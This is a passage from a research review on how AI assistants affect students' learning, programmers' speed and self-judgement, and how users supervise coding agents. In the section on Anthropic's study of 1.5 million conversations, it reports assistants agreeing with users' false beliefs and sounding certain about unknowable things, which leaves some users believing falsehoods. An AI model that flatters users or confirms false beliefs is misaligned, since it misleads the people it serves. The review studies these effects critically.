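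Some of the first gain may not reflect learning. Students with AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain up to a third of the difference. They also warn against concluding that AI will raise learning in general. In the lab, students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, but both groups studied for about 33 minutes, whereas many students outside the lab use AI to finish sooner.

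Gains and losses may also differ after a longer delay. Fan cites a trial of 120 students in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

### Tutors in regular courses

AI companies have since built tutoring modes that ask guiding questions. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized trial of ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students. They prepared for microeconomics and neuroscience exams in sessions of about 40 minutes, using either study mode or Google Search and YouTube. Students with study mode scored roughly 15 percent higher in microeconomics. They also did slightly better in neuroscience, but the difference could have been due to chance, and technical problems had cut into their study time. OpenAI concluded that one-off exam scores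 don't capture how students change over time, and it is now testing a broader set of measures with schools in Estonia.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half their lessons. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Students mostly used the tool as intended. Only 5 percent of conversations focused on getting direct answers, and 2.1 percent of Gemini's messages gave a solution.

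Teachers planned these lessons, put students in pairs at a shared device and led a discussion afterwards. The other classrooms carried on as usual, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the new kind of lesson. Students who started out stronger also gained much more. Google estimates that a student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one the same distance below only about 0.06.

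*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen grades spent their remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor that withholds answers. Students mostly did not use the tutor. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

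The median student messaged Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. If its hints would have helped, this was under-reliance, which the Turkish trial gave little reason to expect. Building the tutor into the exercises may help somewhat. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tried this with more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same district, but the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

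University trials have given conflicting results. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on supervised exams (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Their trial involved 7,200 students, and the instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises. Li and colleagues credit this freedom for the gain. They contrast their trial with others that imposed one tool on everybody and found losses, including a randomized university trial that Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. But Li and colleagues compared classes that had instructor-designed AI with classes that didn't yet have it. No class received a standard tool, so their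 explanation depends on comparing different trials. They also excluded ten classes whose exams didn't reliably prevent AI use, which was sensible, but they hadn't registered this rule in advance.

| Study | Time with AI | Later result compared with no AI | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Four 90-minute sessions | 17% lower | Learning, and students' impressions of it |
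| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Four 90-minute sessions | About the same | Learning, and students' impressions of it |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | About ten minutes | 71% solved, against 77% | Performance and persistence only |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | +0.27 SD, also after a week | Learning and calibration |
| OpenAI | Sessions of about 40 minutes | About 15% higher in microeconomics, no clear difference in neuroscience | Learning only |
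| Google | Eight weeks | +0.26 SD | Learning only |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Two years | +0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year | Learning only |
| Li and colleagues | A university term | +0.32 SD | Learning, engagement and satisfaction only |

(SD = standard deviations.)

### Explanations and finished answers

Researchers often explain these differences by how students use AI. On this account, students learn when they ask for explanations or hints and learn less when they ask for finished answers. Much of the evidence comes from students who chose how to use AI, and those who made different choices may also have differed in other ways.

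In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, which they worked on alone. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the comparison group, who had never had AI. The 12 percent who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89 percent, 12 points more than the comparison group, even though both had worked through the same problems without help. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The people who hadn't used the assistant were presumably better at fractions or more willing to try, although a short, easy test at the start hadn't shown it. The same kind of self-selection could explain some of the difference between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers.

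Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to sort students by how they used AI. About half of those who used it had worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and a third had let it do the work. A week later, the first group's estimated test gain was 0.29 standard deviations and the second group's was 0.19, a small difference given the margins of error. The contrast was clearer in the essays. Students who had let AI do the work wrote essays that were 0.54 standard deviations better while they had it, but this advantage was gone a week later.

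*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports that in a university course on mathematical proof, students who used its chatbot more tended to score lower on the next exam. But less confident students also used it more. Among students with the same exam score, those who rated their own abilities one point higher sent 39 percent fewer messages. The lower scores could therefore be partly due to which students sought help, rather than to the chatbot's effect on them.

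Randomized comparisons avoid this problem, and the Turkish trial is the best known of them. GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same underlying model, but only GPT Base, which gave out answers, did harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* adds further support with an experiment in which 704 people practised fractions. Everyone with an assistant could ask it for a full solution. Between problems, the researchers told some of them how much help they had been requesting and what this meant for their skills. This feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a full solution and raised the odds of a right answer on the later unaided test by about half. Awarding points for using less help changed neither of these odds.

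Fischer, Rau and Rilke found evidence against the idea that effort without help is always good for learning. They randomly divided 334 university students who were preparing for an exam into three groups. One had only the textbook, another could use an AI tutor after first reading alone, and the third could use the tutor throughout. On average, access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, but students who could use it throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to start alone.

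The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. A student practising fractions learns by doing the problems, so a finished answer takes away the practice. But when she is trying to understand a text about gene editing, the answer is itself an explanation. This difference would fit the losses in Turkey and in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, as well as the gains found by Contractor and Reyes and by Fischer and colleagues, though none of these trials compared the two kinds of task directly. For a company, this explanation would mean that the same behaviour, such as asking for an answer and accepting it, could build skill in one conversation and weaken it in another.

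### What students believed they had learned

Neither the Turkish students, who had learned less with AI, nor the Middlebury students, who had learned more, noticed the difference. On a scale from 0 to 10, Middlebury students without AI rated their knowledge of the topic at 1.6 before studying and 4.8 afterwards. Access to AI raised test scores by 6.7 percentage points but raised the second rating by only 0.02 points.

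Contractor and Reyes also asked students how many questions they had got right. Students with and without AI both estimated about 37 percent, when the true average was 51 percent. The students with AI scored higher because they had learned more, but they gave the same estimate, so they underestimated themselves slightly more. By this measure, AI made their calibration a little worse.

Conversely, if AI had lowered the students' scores by ten points while their guesses stayed at 37 percent, the students would have looked better calibrated. A company that found its users estimating their own ability more accurately would therefore need to check whether their unaided performance had fallen.

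The students also estimated how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score. Those who had used only the web and the library expected AI to add 25.2 percentage points, about five times the actual gain of 5.1. Those who had been allowed to use AI estimated 3.8 points. Contractor and Reyes conclude that students judge the size of the benefit accurately only after using AI themselves.

There are reasons to doubt this. More than 80 percent of students at the college already used AI, so most of those who overestimated its benefit five-fold probably had plenty of experience with it. If ordinary use taught students how much AI helps them learn, these students should have known. Some of them may have imagined having AI during the test, in which case a gain of 25 points was a reasonable estimate. An accurate average can also hide large individual errors, if some students guessed far too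 high and others far too low. Still, this is a rare case in which researchers compared the benefit students perceived with the benefit they actually got once the assistant was gone.

Students' satisfaction is a poor guide to how much they have learned. In the trial by Li and colleagues, exam scores rose, but classes with the AI tools got slightly lower ratings in the universities' own course evaluations than classes without them, a difference well within chance. In a survey, students who said the tools had improved their course outnumbered those who said the opposite by 16 to 1, but only 2,019 of the 4,898 students invited replied.

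*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) had people mark which of their answers on an unaided test they thought were right, then subtracted the number that were right from the number they had marked. A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Any of the trials above could have added this measure to its exam, since it takes little time.

Exams are a much weaker measure of whether students can spot an assistant's mistakes. Liu and colleagues supplied their assistant with the solutions, so students had almost no mistakes to catch. Li and colleagues required instructors to test their tools carefully before students used them, and one instructor never released a tool because its answers weren't accurate enough. This testing was right for the students, but it also removed many of the wrong answers needed to measure whether they were getting better or worse at recognising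 errors.

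## What have studies of programmers shown?

In the best-known trial, experienced programmers could not tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down. Programmers who use an assistant deal with its mistakes every day, whereas students in a classroom trial may see few wrong answers. Programmers can also run the code, test it and ask a colleague to read it. So if people can learn from ordinary use to tell when an assistant helps, programmers should be able to.

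### A speed-up that wasn't there

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran this trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects that they had worked on for about five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

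Before the coin flip, developers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. On average they expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent. After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20 percent. But the times they logged themselves showed that tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

The programmers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. Like the people who did small tasks for Yu and colleagues, they knew roughly how long the work would take but not how the assistant would affect that time. Outside experts were even worse at predicting the effect. Economists predicted a time saving of 39 percent, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

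The developers missed the slowdown because each of them did only about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI, and never did the same task both ways. With so few tasks of such different lengths, nobody could reliably notice a 19 percent difference. Their experience gave them little evidence in either direction, so their estimate changed little.

The developers were also free to leave the AI off, so one who knew when it would slow her down could have avoided most of the lost time. Screen recordings show that they used it on about 84 percent of the tasks where they could. Judged only by time, this was over-reliance in the narrow sense, because they did worse than they would have done alone. But some developers said AI made the work less effortful, and it can be sensible to accept slower work in exchange.

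The developers checked the AI's suggestions and accepted fewer than 44 percent of them, and most said they made major changes to its code. So people can be careful about which output to accept and still be wrong about whether asking for it was worthwhile. Becker and colleagues also found no clear sign of improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

### The follow-up trial

The tools have improved a lot since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

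| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI available | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | -4% | -15% to +9% |

METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the result for the original developers as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19 percent more time to 18 percent less. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, points out the opposite mistake in posts that announced an 18 percent productivity boost. Both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

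The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took.

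METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than measured, because the missing tasks are those where developers expected AI to help most. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gave little reason to trust their estimates. Someone who never works without AI also has no comparison that could correct a mistaken belief. Any company that tests its own assistant will face the same refusals.

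METR's update does not give the developers' average estimate of their own speed-up, so we can't tell whether the gap of about 40 points has closed. It could have closed without the developers getting better at estimating, if the tools had improved enough to match their beliefs.

In a later survey, run between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, to estimate AI's effect on their own work. The median respondent said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording, and 3 times as fast. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

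METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they corrected their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the kind of work they do.

Respondents forecast that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, and METR hopes to survey them again. A second survey would show whether people's forecasts match their later reports, but not whether either is accurate, since the two would also match if both were double the true figure.

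A company learns even less by asking whether people like a tool. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, 86 percent were satisfied, but around 60 percent said it saved them less than an hour a week. Satisfaction correlated only weakly with reported time savings (r = 0.34), which were the engineers' own guesses.

### What programmers learn with an assistant

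A programmer who misjudges her speed loses some time, but if she doesn't understand the code, she can't check it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested how well people understand code they have just written with AI help. In the study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

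The paper reports that the group with AI scored 17 percent lower. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. The paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

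The largest gap was on debugging, the skill a person most needs when an assistant's code is wrong. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them something. Those with AI seem to have been partly aware that they had learned less, because they rated their own learning lower than the other group did. However, no participants predicted their quiz scores, so the study can't show how well calibrated they were.

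As in the classroom trials, people who asked for explanations did better than those who asked for finished work. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent on the quiz, close to the group without AI. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39 percent, and the four who kept asking the assistant to find and fix bugs averaged 24 percent. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain after a month of using Trio at work.

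*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that, among 55 students, 85 percent of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code immediately after the session, compared with 48 percent of those who had used it. The students without AI had also spent nearly twice as long on one task, which may explain some of the difference.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record AI use, so Yao inferred it from practice habits. Someone who solves more problems on the first attempt, makes fewer attempts per solved problem and seldom resubmits in quick succession may be getting code from an assistant.

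Among users who had not appeared at two elite contests, a pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or 6 percent of the average gain. Among users who had appeared, the link was not significant, and for some it was reversed. Among users who joined in the AI era and reached the finals of a university contest that bans AI, a shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI select for people who use it to learn rather than to avoid practising.

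Programmers may also solve problems on the first attempt because they have improved, which could explain the result among finalists, or because they are practising on easy problems, which could explain the slower progress among everyone else. The shift in habits did not closely coincide with the release of either Copilot or ChatGPT. Yao's study covers a much longer period than the experiments, but it provides weak evidence that AI caused the change.

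### Students who followed the planted errors

*Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026) tested whether programmers notice when an assistant is wrong, which none of the studies above did. In a single session, 432 undergraduates on computing courses predicted the output of 14 short Python programs, each accompanied by a chatbot's recommendation and reasoning. Six of the recommendations contained planted errors.

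Students followed 86 percent of the misleading recommendations and rejected only 2.4 percent of the correct ones. These average rates correspond to a d' of about 0.9 and an acceptance threshold of about -1.5, so the students had some ability to tell good advice from bad but accepted nearly everything. Pitts and colleagues report that students relied on the chatbot appropriately 61.8 percent of the time. A student who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1 percent.

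Like Shaw and Nave's 80 percent, the 86 percent figure overstates the AI's influence, and the study had no group working without the AI, so we can't tell by how much. Still, the participants were students reading a few lines of code in a language they were studying, which is easier than reviewing a large change to a commercial program.

Students who trusted the chatbot more tended to rely on it less appropriately (r = -0.42). Pitts and colleagues suggest that trusting students examined the advice less closely. But they measured trust after the task, so students who had caught the chatbot in a mistake may have trusted it less. There were also so many planted errors, and students so rarely rejected good advice, that almost any extra suspicion improved a student's score. That might not be true with a more accurate assistant.

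### Do experienced users supervise an agent better?

Many programmers now hand whole tasks to an agent, which edits files and runs commands for minutes at a time. With Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, users must approve each action unless they change the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision varies with tenure. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 percent. Interruptions rose as well, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

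Anthropic interprets its findings to mean that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. They stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when they are needed. This would mean that they had learned, over months of use, to rely on the agent more appropriately. However, the reasons for the interruptions only partly support this interpretation. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

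Experienced users may also have grown complacent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 percent of permission requests, and constant prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Most requests may deserve approval, so the 93 percent doesn't prove carelessness. But a count of auto-approved sessions doesn't distinguish users who switch the prompts off because they are tired of them from discerning users who no longer need them.

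Part of the change may come from the settings. New users start with manual approval and may take a while to find auto-approval or want it. Switching to it could then raise their interruption rate, since users who approve each step have less need to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt each kind of session at a fixed rate, regardless of experience, and sessions of both kinds have the same number of turns. To produce Anthropic's figures, they would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1 percent in the others. That is a large difference, and Anthropic could check it by publishing the two rates separately.

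The rate of auto-approval could also rise without any user changing their behavior. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 of the first group but only 30 of the second reach 750 sessions, the rate will have doubled from 20 to 40 percent. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the data five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions therefore averaged about five a day and is unlikely to resemble the typical new user.

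Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and its data show that people interrupt complex tasks more often. The agent was also improving. Among Anthropic's employees, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Some of the extra approval may therefore have been sensible.

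The most useful additional figure would be the share of the agent's faulty changes that users catch before the code goes into use.

| Explanation | Expected share of faulty changes caught |
|---|---|
| Better-targeted supervision | Holds steady or rises with tenure, even with auto-approval |
| Complacency | Falls with tenure |
| Change of settings | Stays the same within each approval mode |
| Survival of satisfied users | May differ between new and experienced users, but stays the same for any one person |

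This count would have to include faults that users caught at a permission prompt or when reading the finished code, since a new user may catch many errors without interrupting the assistant. Anthropic would also need to follow the same people, compare tasks of similar difficulty and record which model they used. To detect needless suspicion, it would need to measure the share of sound changes that users stopped or rejected.

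The number of interruptions can't replace these figures. Suppose 10 of every 100 turns contain a fault. A user who interrupts 5 turns, 4 of them faulty, catches more faults than one who interrupts 9 turns, 3 of them faulty, although the second appears more vigilant. Fan makes the broader point that usage data record what people produce with help but not whether they are becoming more capable without it.

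A larger sample wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but this averages fewer than two sessions per person, too few to show how people's habits develop.

### Do reviewers catch the defects?

On many software projects, a colleague reviews each proposed change before it joins the shared code and may catch what the agent's user missed. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Most said they spent less time writing code, and their work shifted modestly towards checking it. They consistently felt more productive, although their concentration and mental workload worsened. The survey did not measure how many defects they found.

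Developers may be especially poor judges of security flaws. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review, cites a study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. This miscalibration about the finished code is more dangerous than a mistake about speed because a developer who thinks her code is safe has little reason to ask for a closer look.

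Data from companies suggest that more defects are now getting through. *Vibe Coding* summarises figures from Faros, a vendor of engineering analytics, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than those gains. We would expect more bugs per developer if each one produces more code. The rise in incidents per change is harder to explain this way, though larger changes could partly account for it.

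Even so, this doesn't show that reviewers have become worse at catching defects. If AI puts more defects into each change, more will get through even when reviewers catch the same share. To separate these two explanations, a company would need to know how many defects the code contained before review.

The amount of AI code that developers discard doesn't show whether they are well calibrated either. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which developers readily accepted suggestions at first but ultimately kept only 52 percent of them, so initial acceptance is a poor measure of reliance. The developers may have deleted the faulty suggestions, or they may have deleted sound code that no longer suited the project.

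Little is yet known about whether months of working with AI make people better or worse at reviewing code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* reports that there is limited evidence on how sustained use affects experienced engineers' ability to audit security-critical code. The debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment are a reason for concern, but they come from people using a library for the first time. An engineer who learned to debug long before using AI may keep the skill through regular review, or slowly lose it once an agent does most of the fixing.

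## What have AI companies measured in their own products?

An AI company can follow its users for much longer than most outside researchers can. It may have records of what the same person asked in January and in June, and it knows which version of the assistant answered. The best-known company studies have used such records, or long trials, to measure learning, dependence and possible harm. Some of these measures are closely related to calibration, but the studies don't compare how sure users were with how often they were right.

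### OpenAI's measurement suite

In March 2026, OpenAI announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it is developing with the University of Tartu in Estonia and an education research group at Stanford. It grew out of the study mode trial, which had measured little besides exam scores. The suite has five parts:

1. System instructions set how the assistant behaves. They might tell it to ask for a student's own attempt before helping.
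2. Classifiers search conversations, with identifying details removed, for "learning moments" and label features such as engagement and the correction of errors.
3. A first set of graders scores each learning moment on whether the student achieved her aim and whether the assistant followed good teaching practice.
4. A second set of graders compares the same student's conversations over time, looking for changes in engagement, persistence and metacognitive strategies such as planning and checking one's own work.
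5. Standard tests developed outside OpenAI measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory. Students take them through ChatGPT before, during and after their period of access.

The fourth part is the most unusual because it follows individuals. Suppose a student pastes in a chemistry equation in February and asks for the answer. By May, she proposes her own answer and asks the assistant to check it. The graders could record this as progress, and it may well be. But if the company has meanwhile told the assistant to ask for an attempt first, she will type one whether or not her habits have changed. The first part of the suite can therefore cause the improvement that the fourth part measures.

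The standard tests are a useful check on this, since they don't depend on how a student chats. Students may still do better the second time because they have seen that kind of test before or are a few months older, so the scores need a comparison group.

None of the suite's five parts, as OpenAI describes them, measures calibration. The metacognition measure covers how often and how well students plan, reflect and monitor their work, but a student can monitor her work constantly and still be overconfident about it. The suite could measure calibration with small additions. It already tests how accurately students remember material from earlier conversations. If researchers also asked students how sure they were of each answer, they could draw a calibration curve for students' confidence in their memory. The suite can also take in exam scores from schools, which researchers could compare with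 students' predictions made beforehand.

Jaan Aru, who now works with OpenAI on the Estonian study, has already tested whether students recognise ChatGPT's mistakes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), final-year school students solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong ones. Some had first read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, but it didn't help them reject wrong recommendations. Adding a test like this to the Estonian study and repeating it after six months would take more work, but it would show whether students had become better at rejecting wrong answers.

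### The trial in Estonia

OpenAI and its partners are trying out the suite in AI Leap, a national programme that gives Estonian upper secondary students a modified version of ChatGPT. The app usually asks questions before it helps. Apolitical's case study *AI Leap* gives the example of a student who wants an essay about Greek gods. The app asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT writes it straight away. The developers test the app against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, including whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes.

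OpenAI announced a study of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18, which is about the number who were offered the app. TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation that runs the programme, reports that more than 9,000 students are in the research study. Students got access in late January 2026. By May, 12,417 of the 19,674 invited students had opened an account, and 5,705 (29 percent of those invited) used the app that month.

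Such low use will make any effect harder to detect. If the app raised its users' test scores by 0.2 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average gain among all the students offered it would be only about 0.06. The students in the study may use it more than others, but in OpenAI's earlier trial of study mode, people given the tool also didn't always use it much.

According to Apolitical, the study is a randomized trial that combines chat logs with standardized tests and tracks motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. But the app became available to all students at once, so it is unclear what the comparison group would be. The researchers could randomly vary how the app behaves, but that would show only which version works better, not whether students would learn more without the app. Many students in a group without the app would still use AI, because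 64 to 90 percent of Estonian students already used tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork.

The figures published so far cover usage and opinions. In a spring survey of 182 students, satisfaction averaged 3.07 out of 5, and the rating for helping them learn better averaged 3.21. TI-Hüpe reports that the main complaints were that the app asks too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT is better. But the trial at 19 universities suggested that satisfaction is a poor guide to learning.

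PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report OpenAI published in November, says the company warns that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. The report contains no results on learning. It does include teachers' estimates that AI saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week, but METR found in its first trial that such estimates can be far off.

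Apolitical expected the trial's findings in 2026, but the foundation has scheduled interim results for the 2026/27 school year and results on the programme's impact for a year later. By then the app will have changed, because the foundation plans to make its behaviour more flexible, and the programme will have added vocational schools and new tenth-graders. If results improve in the second year, the researchers will need to work out how much of the improvement comes from the changed app and the new students.

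### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has studied many more people, but only one conversation at a time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to judge and act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" and divide it into three kinds:

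- Reality distortion, where the assistant may give someone a false picture of the world. For example, it might confirm that a series of coincidences proves she is being followed.
- Value judgment distortion, where someone hands her moral judgments to the assistant, for instance by asking whether she or her partner is in the wrong and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion, where someone lets the assistant make a decision or take an action that depends on her values, such as writing a break-up message that she sends word for word.

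The researchers protected users' privacy by having AI models read the conversations for them. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and described what the user and the assistant had done. To find common patterns, the researchers grouped similar descriptions and had a model summarise each group.

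Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ratings of a sample. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. The filter also screened out about a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe on some measure. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against treating their rates as precise.

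Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Each of the other two kinds occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software development.

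These are mostly rates of potential harm. A transcript can show that the assistant told someone her colleagues were plotting against her, but it rarely shows whether she believed it. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion, meaning that the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, in 0.048 percent of conversations. In another 0.018 percent, users had done something that seemed to go against their values, such as sending a message written by Claude and regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the assistant.

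#### The rise in flagged conversations

To look for change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

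The increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it either, because the share also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles.

The people who give feedback may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 are flagged for disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about basic failures, such as code that doesn't run. If a better model cuts those complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the flagged share rises from 5 percent to about 7 percent, even though there are still only 50 flagged conversations. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

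The trend is also a problem for a study of calibration because it compares different conversations in different months and doesn't follow individual users. We would expect the flagged share to rise if people's habits get worse the longer they use the assistant, but also if everyone's habits stayed the same and more vulnerable people signed up.

#### What people gave a thumbs up

Users rated the flagged conversations more favourably than average for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average when someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was much lower when users seemed to have judged or acted against their own values, probably because users expressed regret in many of these conversations.

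This pattern makes sense if people give lower ratings to answers when they notice mistakes. Someone who has just become convinced of a conspiracy theory is pleased because she thinks she has learned something. A company that used approval ratings to judge its users' calibration would therefore miss the errors those users most fully believed.

The ratings are limited evidence of what people want, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Users may have liked Claude's warmth or speed and paid little attention to the claim that caused the problem.

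#### How close this comes to calibration

Of the three kinds, reality distortion is the closest to calibration because it concerns whether people come to believe false things. The researchers found that it came less often from invented facts than from the assistant agreeing with what users already believed, or sounding certain about things nobody could know, such as another person's feelings. This matters for calibration because people are more confident in an answer when it is worded more confidently, as Steyvers and colleagues showed.

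But the rating mainly describes what the assistant did. If a user ignores a flattering reply, the conversation still counts as having potential for distortion, even though the user may be perfectly calibrated. The rating would also miss most everyday miscalibration. If Claude gives a bookkeeper an outdated depreciation rule and she thanks it and leaves, the conversation looks like a success. The model that rates the transcript can flag the error only if it has learned the current rule, and it may well make the same mistake, since it is also a version of Claude.

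Sharma and colleagues also rated "reliance and dependency", with signs such as distress about message limits and asking whether to shower or eat first. In this report's terms, this is dependence, which is not in itself evidence of poor calibration.

### Trials that last for weeks

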